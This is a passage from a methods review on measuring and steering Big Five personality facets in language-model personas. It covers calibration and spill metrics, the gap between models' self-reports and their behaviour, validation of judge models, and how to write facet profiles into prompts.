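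A spread ratio far below 1 means the characters have become too similar. A ratio of 1 is weak evidence of success, since random answers could also produce it. For a single facet, the slope equals the correlation times the spread ratio. If the spread ratio is 1 and the slope is 0.3, the correlation is also 0.3, so the characters differ as much as intended but mostly in ways unrelated to their targets.

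### Comparing facet correlations with people's

A model might hit its targets reasonably well and still link facets in ways that people don't. Checking this requires a large set of personas with realistic profiles. The researcher calculates the correlations between all 435 pairs of facets, does the same for people, and measures the distance between the two tables:

distance = (1/435) Σ |*r*(model) − *r*(people)|

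The BIG5-CHAT project, which trains personality into a model's weights, also uses a matrix distance.

An average over all pairs can hide the failure that matters most for facets, which is that the model nearly merges the facets within each domain. Suppose that sibling facets correlate at 0.4 in people and 0.9 in the model, while correlations between facets from different domains are exactly right. Only 75 of the 435 pairs are siblings, so the overall distance is 75 × 0.5 / 435 = 0.09. The distance for sibling pairs alone is 0.5, so a report should list it separately.

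Correlating the two tables is a weaker test than measuring the distance between them, because a model that doubled every human correlation would still score a perfect 1. Milano and Marocco found that the correlations between the five domains in their simulated population tracked the human ones, with a correlation of about 0.95, which they accurately describe as preserving the pattern of signs. Much of this agreement was built in, because they had drawn the domain levels from human data.

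As a useful precaution, their method samples each answer from the model's probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one. Always taking the most likely answer would remove the noise that weakens correlations in people, so the model's facets would look more alike than they should.

Scale length has a similar effect. Two facets with a true correlation of 0.70 should show an observed correlation of about 0.53 on four-item scales with alphas of 0.75, but about 0.62 on ten-item scales with alphas of 0.88. The human table therefore has to come from the same inventory as the model's. The human answers used in *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* would supply one for the IPIP-NEO-300.

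### Four kinds of fidelity

Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Imperfect*, organise most of these checks into a scheme for simulated populations.

| Kind of fidelity | What it compares | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal | the distribution of scores on each trait, in the simulation and in people | Jensen–Shannon divergence (zero for identical distributions), shift in the mean, ratio of variances |
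| Calibration | each character's score and its target | slope, *R*² and error from the line: score = α + β × target |
| Association | correlations between traits | simulated correlation minus human correlation |
| Transfer | links between traits and later behaviour | simulated slope minus human slope |

A fifth kind, for reasoning tests, asks whether the simulated characters make the same types of mistakes as people.

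A model can score well on some of the four kinds of fidelity and badly on others. If a simulation reproduced a thousand human profiles perfectly but assigned each one to the wrong character, its marginal and association fidelity would be perfect, but its calibration would be close to zero. Calibration also needs more than one number. Model B would get an *R*² of about 0.95, because *R*² is the squared correlation and doesn't measure the flattening.

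Weatherhead and colleagues applied the scheme to 473 adults and seven simulated populations played by four models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each prompt gave a character's level on the five domains, enjoyment of effortful thinking, and cognitive reflection, the habit of checking a tempting first answer. The targets and checks were at the domain level, and the Big Five questionnaire had only ten items, too few to measure facets.

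The models did well on the questionnaires, with calibration *R*² for the Big Five between 0.79 and 0.96. People showed eight detectable correlations between domains, and Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro each preserved seven of them. A correlation counted as preserved if the simulated value had the same sign as the human one and was not detectably different from it. With 471 respondents on each side, the two values could differ by about 0.12 and still meet this standard.

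The models did much worse at everything else. Every Claude Sonnet 4.6 character got full marks on both tests of cognitive reflection, no matter how unreflective it was prompted to be. All seven populations greatly overproduced 8 to 11 of the 15 behaviours that Weatherhead and colleagues coded, such as consulting official guidance before taking a medicine. In people, five of these behaviours were reliably linked to reflection. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash reproduced three of the links and DeepSeek V4-Pro reproduced one. This is good evidence that calibration on a questionnaire doesn't guarantee the other kinds of fidelity, though the transfer test concerned reflection, not the Big Five.

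Applying the scheme to facets would require many more comparisons. Weatherhead and colleagues don't correct for multiple tests, and they expect about one comparison in twenty to look like a departure by chance. The thirty facets form 435 pairs, so comparing them all would produce about 22 false alarms.

### Moving one facet at a time

A good match to a profile doesn't show that a developer can control each facet separately. The direct test is to change one facet and see what else changes.

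The researcher starts with a baseline character whose facets are near the middle of the scale. They then raise the target for one facet, give the whole inventory again and record the change in all thirty scores. Repeating this for every facet produces a thirty-by-thirty table, with a row for each facet the researcher tried to move and a column for each facet measured. Each row contains one change in the target facet, five in the other facets of its domain and 24 in facets of other domains.

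Convergent and discriminant validity also apply to interventions. An attempt to change Assertiveness should change the Assertiveness score more than the other 29 facet scores.

The two invented rows below show why the siblings need their own columns. Both methods try to raise Assertiveness by one point.

| Change in | Friendliness | Gregariousness | Assertiveness | Activity Level | Excitement-Seeking | Cheerfulness | Extraversion |
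| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Method 1 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Method 2 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |

Both raise extraversion by 0.4, so a domain score can't distinguish them. The ratio of spill to on-target change can:

spill ratio = average |change in the other facets| / |change in the target facet|

The ratio for sibling facets is 0.3 / 0.9 = 0.33 for Method 1 and 1.0 for Method 2. Method 2 controls extraversion as a whole and cannot control Assertiveness separately. Calculating the same ratio for the 24 facets in other domains shows whether a method also makes characters kinder or more anxious.

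The full test is feasible. Raising and lowering each of the thirty facets takes sixty runs of the inventory, and a baseline and a neutral control bring the total to 62. With the IPIP-NEO-120, this requires 7,440 answers for each wording of the prompts. *Facet-Level Persona Control by Trait-Activated Routing* (2026) already provides a dataset with high and low examples for every facet.

The closest existing experiment covers 24 broader traits, including agreeableness, neuroticism and power-seeking. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, raised each trait in turn in three models. They used system prompts, worked examples, training on demonstrations and reinforcement learning, though not every method on every model. A judge model then scored the results on all 24 traits. They define the spill from trait A to trait B as

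*S*(A → B) = score on B after raising A − score on B before

with scores in standard deviations, after a transformation that keeps differences near the ends of the scale from shrinking. The average change in other traits was typically about a quarter of the change in the target trait, with a median ratio of 0.27. Sibling facets are more closely related than most of these traits, so their ratios would probably be higher.

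The experiment also shows why a neutral control is necessary, because some scores changed almost regardless of which trait the training targeted. In Qwen3.5-9B, for example, training aimed at other traits lowered the score for caring about the user by 0.99 on average, and training on data chosen to target no particular trait lowered it by 0.34. Subtracting the change after a neutral intervention is a safer way to correct for this drift than subtracting the average of each column in the table, which for facets would also remove effects that sibling facets share.

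Hunter and colleagues excluded 24 of their 240 main runs because the target trait moved too little or in the wrong direction. This is reasonable for studying spill, since dividing by a tiny on-target change would give a meaningless ratio. But these runs should count as failures in any claim about control.

Some published measures of spill are based on correlations and have the same weakness as a correlation between target and score. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, steered the five domains by changing models' internal activations in ten steps of increasing strength. For each target domain they correlated its scores with those of each other domain over the steps. They call the average size of these correlations leakage:

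leakage = average over targets *i* of [average over the other four domains *j* of |*r*ᵢⱼ|]

Leakage was 0.4 for Qwen3-8B and 0.7 for Gemma-3-12B. Blas and colleagues interpret leakage as how far the other traits move per unit of steering, but a correlation doesn't measure that. If agreeableness rises by two points while neuroticism falls linearly with it by 0.1, their correlation is −1, which counts as maximum leakage. The spill ratio would be 0.1 divided by 2, or 0.05.

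### How much spill is human-like

Zero spill is not always the right goal. Very assertive people are usually somewhat more sociable than average, so a model that raises Assertiveness without changing any sibling facet may be producing a rather unusual person.

Human data show how much a sibling should move. For a change in facet *f*, the expected change in facet *g* is

expected change in *g* = *r* × (*s_g* / *s_f*) × change in *f*

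where *r* is the human correlation between the two facets and *s* is each facet's standard deviation. In Soto and John's sample, Sociability and Assertiveness correlated at 0.54. A rise of one standard deviation in Assertiveness should therefore bring a rise of about 0.54 standard deviations in Sociability. The excess spill is the measured change minus the expected one.

The sign of the expected change also matters. *ActTraitBench* (2026), which compares models' self-reports on the BFI-2 with their decisions, found some links between different domains and checked them against human answers. In people, extraversion correlated at −0.44 with neuroticism and at 0.39 with conscientiousness. Someone who raises a character's extraversion should therefore expect neuroticism to drop, and a measure that averages absolute changes would wrongly count that drop as an error.

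This benchmark comes from differences between people, so it doesn't show that a person who became more assertive would also become more sociable. It is still a fair standard for a fictional character, because a reader's idea of a typical assertive person comes from those same differences.

However, it applies only where the request leaves the other facets open. The character at the start of this section has targets of 4.5 for Assertiveness and 2.0 for Gregariousness. If raising Assertiveness also raises Gregariousness above 2.0, the model has missed a target, even if the two facets tend to rise together in people. A complete test would therefore run each change twice, once with the other 29 targets in the prompt and once without them. The first run tests whether the model can hold the other facets at their targets, and the second tests whether the facets left open change as they would in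 people.

Current models follow the human pattern only loosely. Hunter and colleagues used human trait correlations to predict the spill from training on demonstrations, and their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.32 with the results. Agreement among the three models' patterns was about 0.69, so noise alone doesn't explain the low correlation. Training a model to be cooperative lowered its agreeableness, although a rise was expected from human data. Blas and colleagues tested whether changes in their steered models followed four links between domains found in people, and only 46% of testable cases had the expected signs. Neither study measured facets, so it is still unknown how much human-like spill occurs between sibling facets.

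### A minimum report for facet-level control

A study that claims to control thirty facets should give at least the following:

- The level at which it set the targets and the level at which it scored the results, with the inventory, the number of items per facet, and the number of personas and prompt wordings.
- The signed and absolute error for each facet, after correction for response bias, next to the error that noise alone would produce.
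- The rank correlation, slope and spread ratio for each facet across personas, and the number of facets that pass thresholds fixed in advance for both order and size.
- The pooled correlation and slope across sibling facets, compared with those of the same model when it receives only the five domain averages. If the facet targets don't improve on that baseline, the study has shown control of domains.
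- The distance between the model's facet correlations and those of people who took the same inventory, with the 75 sibling pairs reported separately.
- The full thirty-by-thirty table of changes, with a neutral control and every failed attempt included.
- At least one result from outside the questionnaire, since a model can answer an inventory by reading its own instructions, as Bin Tareaf points out.

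## Reading facets from conversation and behaviour

A model whose prompt describes it as orderly can deny on a questionnaire that it leaves its belongings around, then answer a request for a travel plan with unsorted tips. It would score high on Orderliness even though its user saw no sign of that trait. Researchers also have to look at what the model writes and chooses to find out which character users meet.

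### What models report and what they do

Earlier studies found that models' Big Five scores often fail to predict their behaviour. This could mean that self-reports are uninformative, or only that the Big Five are the wrong traits for a language model. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tests these two explanations with an inventory written for language models. Its 300 items cover habits such as hedging, refusing and adding unrequested detail ("I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for").

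In March 2026, 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a fresh context. Their answers formed five factors, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. None matched a Big Five domain. The inventory looked excellent by the usual internal standards, with nearly identical factors in two halves of the data and every alpha at least 0.93.

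Contreras then sent each model 20 ordinary user requests, five times each, which produced 2,500 replies. Three judge models (language models that rate the text of other models) scored all the replies on the five factors, and 151 people scored a sample of 300. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and judge models | People and judge models |
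| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and judge models mostly agreed about which models were cautious, bold or wordy, but the models' own answers predicted these ratings very poorly. Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain the poor prediction, because correlations of 0.55 to 0.78 would still be possible with that much noise. The clearest failure is guardedness, where Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

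Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 is uncertain, and Contreras estimates that confirming it would take about 50 models. Self-reported verbosity hardly predicted the number of words in a reply (a correlation of 0.12), so it seems to reflect unrequested extras more than length.

These are comparisons between models without personas. They are good evidence against using a questionnaire to decide which model is more cautious, but they don't test whether one model behaves differently when it plays an orderly character than when it plays a messy one.

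*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of measuring the Big Five in eight open-weight models. The models completed the BFI-44 and the ten-item BFI-10. They were also scored on 104 real questions that people had put to chatbots, Reddit or an advice column, each with five possible replies. In earlier work, 681 people had completed the BFI-10 and rated how close these replies were to their own thinking. Their answers showed which replies appeal to agreeable people, for example, and a model's agreeableness score was the average log-probability it gave to those replies.

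Within each model, the BFI-44 and BFI-10 questionnaires gave similar rankings of the five domains, with an average rank correlation of 0.77. The ranking from real questions correlated at only 0.26 with the BFI-44 ranking and 0.11 with the BFI-10 ranking.

Song and colleagues blame the wording of questionnaire items, which makes the trait being measured obvious and so lets a model answer all the items for that trait alike. They asked seven of the models whether a given item measured a given trait. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models averaged 0.84 for BFI-44 items and 0.10 for the real questions with their replies.

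Personas widened the gap between questionnaire answers and replies in a related test on personal values, where seven models played demographic characters such as an elderly or a right-wing person. Their questionnaire answers mostly shifted in the same direction as the differences between real groups, but the probabilities of their replies did so only half the time, no better than chance.

The probability scores also have problems. The rankings cover only five domains, and their correlations with the BFI-44 ranged from −0.50 to 0.90 across the eight models. The scoring formula also doesn't correct for length, although a long reply is usually less probable than a short one whatever trait it expresses. The study therefore shows that the two methods can't replace each other, but it doesn't show that the probabilities give the true profile.

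### Interviews, scenarios, dialogue and choices

Interviews were an early alternative to self-report scales. In InCharacter (2024), Xintao Wang and colleagues interviewed role-playing models and compared the personality in each model's answers with an outside reference for the character. *Crafting Customisable Characters with LLMs* (2024) also used interviews, because self-report scales can conflict with the personality a character shows.

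Free answers reveal more than a number from 1 to 5, but they need scoring, usually by a judge model. Interviews also still rely on self-description, so a model can describe orderly habits that it never shows. *ArcANE* (2026) notes that InCharacter doesn't test characters at particular points in their story, and that role-playing models often drift into generic replies over time, which a single interview would miss.

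Scenario questions with fixed options don't need a judge. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024) introduces TRAIT, a set of 8,000 such questions based on the 44 items of the BFI and 27 items on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. GPT-4 expanded these items into 1,600 descriptions of behaviour, placed each in five everyday situations and wrote four possible actions for each situation, two typical of high scorers and two of low scorers. In one extraversion question, someone who walks to clear their mind finds that inviting friends makes the walks less peaceful. The options include walking alone and inviting another friend to a class.

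When eight models could write freely, they refused an average of 54% of BFI items but only 3% of TRAIT questions. Two psychologists checked 200 TRAIT options and correctly identified 97.5% of them as high or low in the trait. Reordering the options changed 34% of TRAIT answers and 62% of BFI answers. Rewording a question changed about a quarter of the answers in both. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026) still uses TRAIT.

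The models' choices depend heavily on the situation, though. For more than half of the extraversion descriptions, the models chose one way in two of the five situations and the other way in the remaining three. A facet score based on one or two scenarios would therefore mostly reflect the researcher's choice of scenarios.

TRAIT scores only whole traits. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o assign each question to one of the thirty facets, but only to check that the questions covered the facets evenly. Someone could calculate facet scores from these labels after checking them.

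A scenario answer is still a statement about what to do rather than an action. Contreras's inventory included 60 scenario items on the same habits as the rating items, but the two kinds of item produced unrelated rankings of the 25 models (average correlation −0.07). At least one kind must therefore be a poor guide to behaviour, and both may be.

Rating ordinary dialogue comes closest to what users experience. *PsyPlay* (2025) assesses characters by the personality they show in conversation instead of giving them a test. In *Exploring a Gamified Personality Assessment Method through Interaction with LLM Agents* (2025), three psychologists rated role-playing agents on the BFI-44 without knowing which domain each prompt had set. The average rating was above 4.5 out of 5 for every domain. This is good evidence that experts can recognise a strongly prompted domain, but an obvious extravert is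 much easier to recognise than a character who is assertive and unsociable. Dialogue ratings also need many texts, because an ordinary request may give the model no opportunity to show the trait.

The last option is to give the model a task in which the trait should affect its choices. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han et al., 2026) tested 11 models on four such tasks: a card game about risk, a test of resistance to social pressure, a test of honesty about confidence, and a word-association test for stereotypes. Big Five scores predicted almost nothing about behaviour on these tasks, even when the questionnaire was in the same conversation as the task. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, only one showed a statistically significant link in the expected direction.

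Even in people, broad traits rarely correlate with a specific behaviour at more than about 0.20. Questions about the exact behaviour did better. Models' stated attitudes and intentions, such as whether they meant to turn cards carefully in this game, correlated with their choices at 0.40 on average, excluding the stereotype test. But the correlation for social pressure disappeared when the questions and the task were in separate conversations, so on that task the models had probably been following their earlier answers. Personas made self-reports more consistent between conversations but did not bring behaviour into line with them, so a questionnaire alone is a poor check on how a model with a persona will behave.

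Facets are narrower than domains, so they may predict such choices better, as they do slightly in people. This study scored only domains, so it did not test this. A facet version would need many tasks, because each task covers only one or two traits. A model's ability can also hide a trait, as it did in the reflection tests that Weatherhead and colleagues used.

### Facets that rarely show in chat

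*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* uses only six of the fifteen BFI-2 facets. It drops facets that seldom come up in chats with an assistant, such as Aesthetic Sensitivity, which usually shows only when people talk about art or beauty. It also drops facets that look like another facet of the same trait in chat, which is why it keeps Productiveness but not Organization. The choice rests on judgement and on the topics of public chat datasets, not on a test of which of the fifteen facets readers could detect.

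The study measures each facet with a self-report, scenario questions with fixed scores, and open questions whose answers a judge model rates. This takes 192 model calls per persona: 90 for the self-report, 30 for the scenarios, and 72 for writing and judging the open answers. With the same number of questions per facet, thirty facets would take 960 calls. That is practical for a few characters but harder for thousands.

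Four models played 75 well-known people and fictional characters. Visitors to a public website had voted on the personality of each one, and these are the correlations with their votes.

| Facet | Self-report | Scenarios | Open answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Respectfulness | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Emotional Volatility | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Productiveness | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Intellectual Curiosity | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
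| Creative Imagination | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Assertiveness | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The low figure for Assertiveness may come from the votes used as the reference rather than from the models. The website's visitors voted on the five domains, so the study compares Assertiveness with votes on extraversion. A character can be extraverted without being assertive, and Kajonius and Johnson found that Assertiveness is associated mostly with conscientiousness. With 75 characters, the margins of error for most facets also overlap, so Assertiveness may not be the hardest facet to portray.

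The prompt had a large effect that the averages don't show. In one of the five conditions, the prompt stated the character's traits outright, and self-reports correlated with the votes at 0.95, a result that is close to circular. When the prompt contained only dialogue or a description drawn from it, the correlation was about 0.30, and self-reports did about as well as the other two methods.

*FACET* (Arumugam, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) used interviews in which 1,332 adults aged 55 to 64 told their life stories, in about 2,500 words on average. The participants had also completed the NEO PI-R, which provided real facet scores. From each transcript, a program predicted whether the person scored high or low on each of the thirty facets, using a language model's representation of the text and counts of emotional and other kinds of words.

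The measure of success was the AUC, the chance that the program ranks a random high scorer above a random low scorer. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.50. The table shows the results for 266 people who were not in the training data.

| Domain | Easiest facet | Hardest facet | Average AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | Liberalism, 0.74 | Emotionality, 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Conscientiousness | Self-Efficacy, 0.73 | Cautiousness, 0.63 | 0.66 |
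| Extraversion | Cheerfulness, 0.71 | Excitement-Seeking, 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Agreeableness | Trust, 0.71 | Modesty, 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Neuroticism | Anxiety, 0.64 | Self-Consciousness, 0.57 | 0.60 |

Some agreeableness facets are clearly more visible than others. The gap between Trust and Modesty is about three times its likely sampling error, though comparing the highest and lowest of six facets exaggerates the gap. The differences between neuroticism facets could easily be noise.

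It is more certain that the facets differ than that they fall in this order. Arumugam and colleagues used a single split of the data. They also report that Hussain and colleagues, using a different model trained on the same interviews, found neuroticism and extraversion the easiest domains to recover. Elderly storytellers also use language differently from chatbots, so a developer shouldn't apply this ranking to an assistant.

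### Siblings that look alike

An AUC above 0.50 also doesn't show that a program has detected the facet itself. Someone high in Intellect tends to be fairly high in Imagination too, so a program that detected only general openness would score above chance on all six openness facets. Arumugam and colleagues didn't test whether their prediction for one facet matched that facet better than it matched the other facets of the same trait.

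The persona-consistency study ran a test of this kind. A facet passed if its scores from two methods agreed significantly, and agreed more than scores for different facets did. Respectfulness and Emotional Volatility passed every time. For the well-known characters, Creative Imagination scores agreed more than scores for different facets in only 33% of comparisons across methods and 18% of comparisons within one method. For personas drawn from ordinary chats, Creative Imagination and Intellectual Curiosity were the two weakest facets. They are also the only two of the six facets that share a domain, so the study distinguished facets least well in the only domain where it measured more than one.

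Judge models struggle even to tell domains apart. In *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave judges dialogue written to show one trait and asked how well it fitted various descriptions. When the one wrong description was of the opposite level of the same domain, GPT-5.4 preferred the right description in 97% of cases. When there were two wrong descriptions involving other domains, it put the right one first in only 44.6%.

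The drop is smaller than it looks, because the second test allows more ways to make an error and counts ties as errors. If each pair is counted separately and a tie counts as half, the two figures are 98.5% and 78.9%. Some of the remaining errors may also be reasonable, since a reply written to show agreeableness can suit an extravert too. Even so, it is evidently much easier to recognise whether a trait is high or low than to recognise which trait it is. Sibling facets should be harder to tell apart than domains.

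Li and colleagues split the judgement into three questions: what the reply tries to do, how it treats the other person, and what its style is. This raised the share of pairs that a Qwen2.5 judge got right on the harder test from 71.7% to 80.9%, but nobody has tried the method on facets.

### Validating a judge facet by facet

Human ratings are the standard for checking a judge, but one person's rating of one reply is unreliable. Averaging ratings from several people improves reliability, and the formula for alpha gives the size of the improvement when raters take the place of items. In Contreras's study, agreement on individual replies ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 depending on the factor. If these figures describe single raters, a reliability of 0.75 would require between four and fourteen raters per reply.

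A facet study with twenty texts per facet and seven raters per text would need 4,200 ratings. Contreras paid people $2.50 for six ratings, so 4,200 would cost about $1,750, which is little compared with the cost of training a model. Researchers could also reuse the rated texts to check later judges.

Neither the raters nor the judge should know which facet a text is meant to show. The judge prompt in the persona-consistency study names the facet, and a judge looking for Assertiveness may find it in a text that is merely energetic. The prompt is otherwise careful. For one Assertiveness question, it describes behaviour for each score, from hardly ever stating a view (1) to persuading others and holding firm under disagreement (5). It also tells the judge to ignore vivid writing and length, and to look for evidence against a high score. A safer prompt would ask for ratings of all six Extraversion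 facets in random order and leave out the persona and the model's name.

The judge should also be a different model from the one that wrote the training data. If one model does both jobs and confuses assertiveness with rudeness, it will write rude examples and then give full marks to a model that has learned to be rude. The same applies to a classifier that selects examples for steering.

Using a judge from another developer reduces this risk but does not remove it. None of Contreras's judges rated a model from its own developer, yet on responsiveness their scores agreed with the models' self-reports much better than human scores did (0.53 against 0.18). This difference was only just significant, in a single test. The judges showed a clearer bias related to length. Their verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for human ratings.

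Adding more judges doesn't solve this either. In the persona-consistency study, replacing the judge with either of two others changed the correlations by only about 0.02, so the result doesn't depend on one judge. But all three could share a bias.

A confusion table is the most informative check for sibling facets. In the invented example below, writers produce 50 texts for each extraversion facet, and a judge picks the facet that each text shows best.

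| Intended facet | Friendliness | Gregariousness | Assertiveness | Activity Level | Excitement-Seeking | Cheerfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friendliness | 27 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Gregariousness | 14 | 24 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Assertiveness | 1 | 1 | 38 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Activity Level | 0 | 2 | 13 | 29 | 5 | 1 |
| Excitement-Seeking | 0 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 34 | 1 |
| Cheerfulness | 16 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 26 |

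Every answer this judge gives is an extraversion facet, so a check of the domain alone would give it a perfect score. It picks the right facet for 178 of the 300 texts (59%), compared with 17% for guessing. But only 27 of its 58 Friendliness answers are correct. If a developer used it to test whether a model had become friendlier, a high score could easily mean that the model had become more cheerful instead.

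Human raters should fill in the same table. If they separate Friendliness from Cheerfulness and the judge doesn't, the judge needs a better prompt or should be replaced. If the raters confuse the two as often as the judge does, either the texts are poor or the facets look alike in writing. The writers can then try situations that separate them, such as a friendly reply to bad news, which gives little occasion for cheerfulness. If that fails too, the two facets should get a single combined score.

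## Writing a facet profile into the prompt

The simplest way to give a model a character is to describe it in the prompt. This needs no training and works with any chat model. But someone has to choose thirty target scores, turn them into words, and check whether the model can follow so many instructions at once.

### One profile in three formats

The table shows six extraversion targets in three formats for the character from the earlier example, who is warm and takes charge but dislikes crowds and thrills. The behavioural descriptions are invented.

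| Facet | Target (1 to 5) | Graded adjectives | Number (0 to 100) | Behavioural description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friendliness | 4.5 | very friendly | 88 | Puts strangers at ease within minutes |
| Gregariousness | 2.0 | introverted, silent | 25 | Skips most parties and sees friends one at a time |
| Assertiveness | 4.5 | very bold, very assertive | 88 | Takes over when a group can't decide |
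| Activity Level | 3.0 | neither inactive nor active | 50 | Works steadily and leaves time to rest |
| Excitement-Seeking | 1.5 | very unenergetic, very unadventurous | 13 | Avoids risks, even on holiday |
| Cheerfulness | 2.5 | a bit gloomy | 38 | Smiles at a good joke but seldom laughs |

The adjectives come from Serapio-García and colleagues, who give most facets one or two pairs of opposites. They grade each pair in nine levels, from "extremely unfriendly" through "neither unfriendly nor friendly" to "extremely friendly", so a target *t* becomes level 2*t* − 1. *SAC* (2025) also sets intensity with adjectives, but for the sixteen traits of the 16PF, a different personality model.

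Adjectives are short and familiar, but some fit their facets badly. "Silent" marks low Gregariousness, so the character above is supposed to be both silent and very assertive. The list also puts "unenergetic" under Excitement-Seeking, although the word better describes low Activity Level. It has three pairs each for Altruism, Anxiety, Artistic Interests and Intellect but only one for each of seventeen other facets, so a prompt that uses the whole list emphasises some facets more than others.

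Numbers are the most compact format, but the model has to infer how someone with an 88 in Friendliness would behave. The prompt should also specify whether 50 means the middle of the answer scale or the average person's score, since the two are far apart for facets like Altruism.

Behavioural descriptions leave less to interpretation. In *LikeBench*, Rahman, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a language model describe each of 35 facets, including the thirty from the Big Five, at five levels from "low" to "high", giving 175 descriptions. Five levels are coarser than nine, and a target of 4.5 has to be rounded. The one description they quote, for high Imagination, begins "Has a vivid imagination", which is almost word for word an IPIP item. A good inventory score could therefore come from matching phrases.

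Rahman and colleagues used their characters as simulated users to rate five assistants. They argue that detailed descriptions make such users more distinctive than labels like "high extraversion" do. The format is promising, but they did not measure whether the simulated users displayed their assigned facets.

### Choosing the thirty numbers

A writer can pick the scores for a single fictional character, but a program has to draw them for a simulated population. Drawing each facet independently, the obvious method, produces people with strange personalities.

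In Soto and John's data, Sociability and Assertiveness correlate at 0.54. If scores follow a normal distribution, about 0.6% of people are at least one standard deviation above average on one of these facets and at least one below on the other. Drawing the two scores independently raises this to 5%. There are 75 sibling pairs, so nearly every character drawn this way will have several rare combinations.

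Clear extraverts would also be rare. Only 0.7% of characters drawn this way would average at least one standard deviation above the mean across the six extraversion facets, compared with about 8% if facets of the same trait correlated at 0.4.

The remedy is to draw correlated scores. For two facets with a correlation of *r*, draw two independent standard normal numbers, *z*₁ and *e*, and calculate

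*z*₂ = *r z*₁ + √(1 − *r*²) *e*

With *r* = 0.54, *z*₁ = 1.5 and *e* = −0.5, the second score is 0.81 − 0.42 = 0.39. If the two scores were drawn independently, it would be −0.5. For all thirty facets, the program needs the human correlation table *R* and a matrix *L* for which *LL*ᵀ = *R*. It multiplies *L* by thirty independent draws to get thirty correlated scores, then converts each score using that facet's human mean and standard deviation. Scores beyond the ends of the scale have to be cut off.

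Copying the profiles of randomly chosen people from a large dataset is even simpler, and it preserves features that a normal distribution misses. But copied profiles include the measurement error in those people's answers. A researcher who draws profiles from a correlation table can first correct the correlations for that error.

Rahman and colleagues use a program that draws facet levels at random and then shifts them towards an archetype, such as a supportive mentor or a contrarian expert. The shift makes Trust, Cooperation and warmth rise or fall together, but the archetypes, not human data, determine how strongly they are linked.

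Independent draws are still useful for testing control because they separate facets that usually go together. A researcher testing whether a model can raise Assertiveness without raising Sociability needs many characters who are high in only one.

### 104 adjectives at nine levels

Serapio-García and colleagues ran a large test of adjective prompts, later published as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. They mapped Lewis Goldberg's list of 70 adjectives that mark the five domains to the thirty IPIP-NEO facets. A trained psychometrician then added adjectives to fill the gaps, bringing the total to 104, or 52 pairs.

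The first experiment set one domain at a time and left the other four out of the prompt. Five domains at nine levels gave 45 profiles. In the extraversion profiles, "a bit" came before each adjective at level 6 (slightly high) and "extremely" at level 9. Combining each profile with the 50 biographies from the validation study gave 2,250 prompts, and each model answered all 300 items of the IPIP-NEO-300 under every prompt.

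The second experiment set all five domains at once, each to "extremely low" or "extremely high". That gives 2⁵ = 32 profiles and, with the biographies, 1,600 prompts.

The table averages the results over the five domains. "Points moved" is the difference between the median scores at the lowest and highest settings, and the maximum is 4.

| Model | Rank correlation, one domain set | Points moved, one domain set | Points moved, all five set |
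| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.94 | 2.01 | 0.62 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.97 | 3.02 | 2.38 |
| Flan-PaLMChilla 62B | 0.98 | 3.15 | 2.18 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.96 | 3.67 | 2.53 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.70 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 0.94 | 2.73 | 1.25 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.95 | 3.14 | 1.33 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | at least 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.90 | 2.56 | 1.34 |
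| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.87 | 2.46 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.97 | 2.95 | 1.87 |
| GPT-4o | 0.97 | 3.54 | 2.52 |

When the prompt set one domain, almost every model's scores followed the order of the nine levels, but the size of the change varied widely between models. Mistral 7B Instruct's scores covered less than a fifth of the available range. In Flan-PaLMChilla 62B, the model the paper plots in detail, domains the prompt did not mention stayed fairly stable, and conscientiousness and neuroticism drifted the most.

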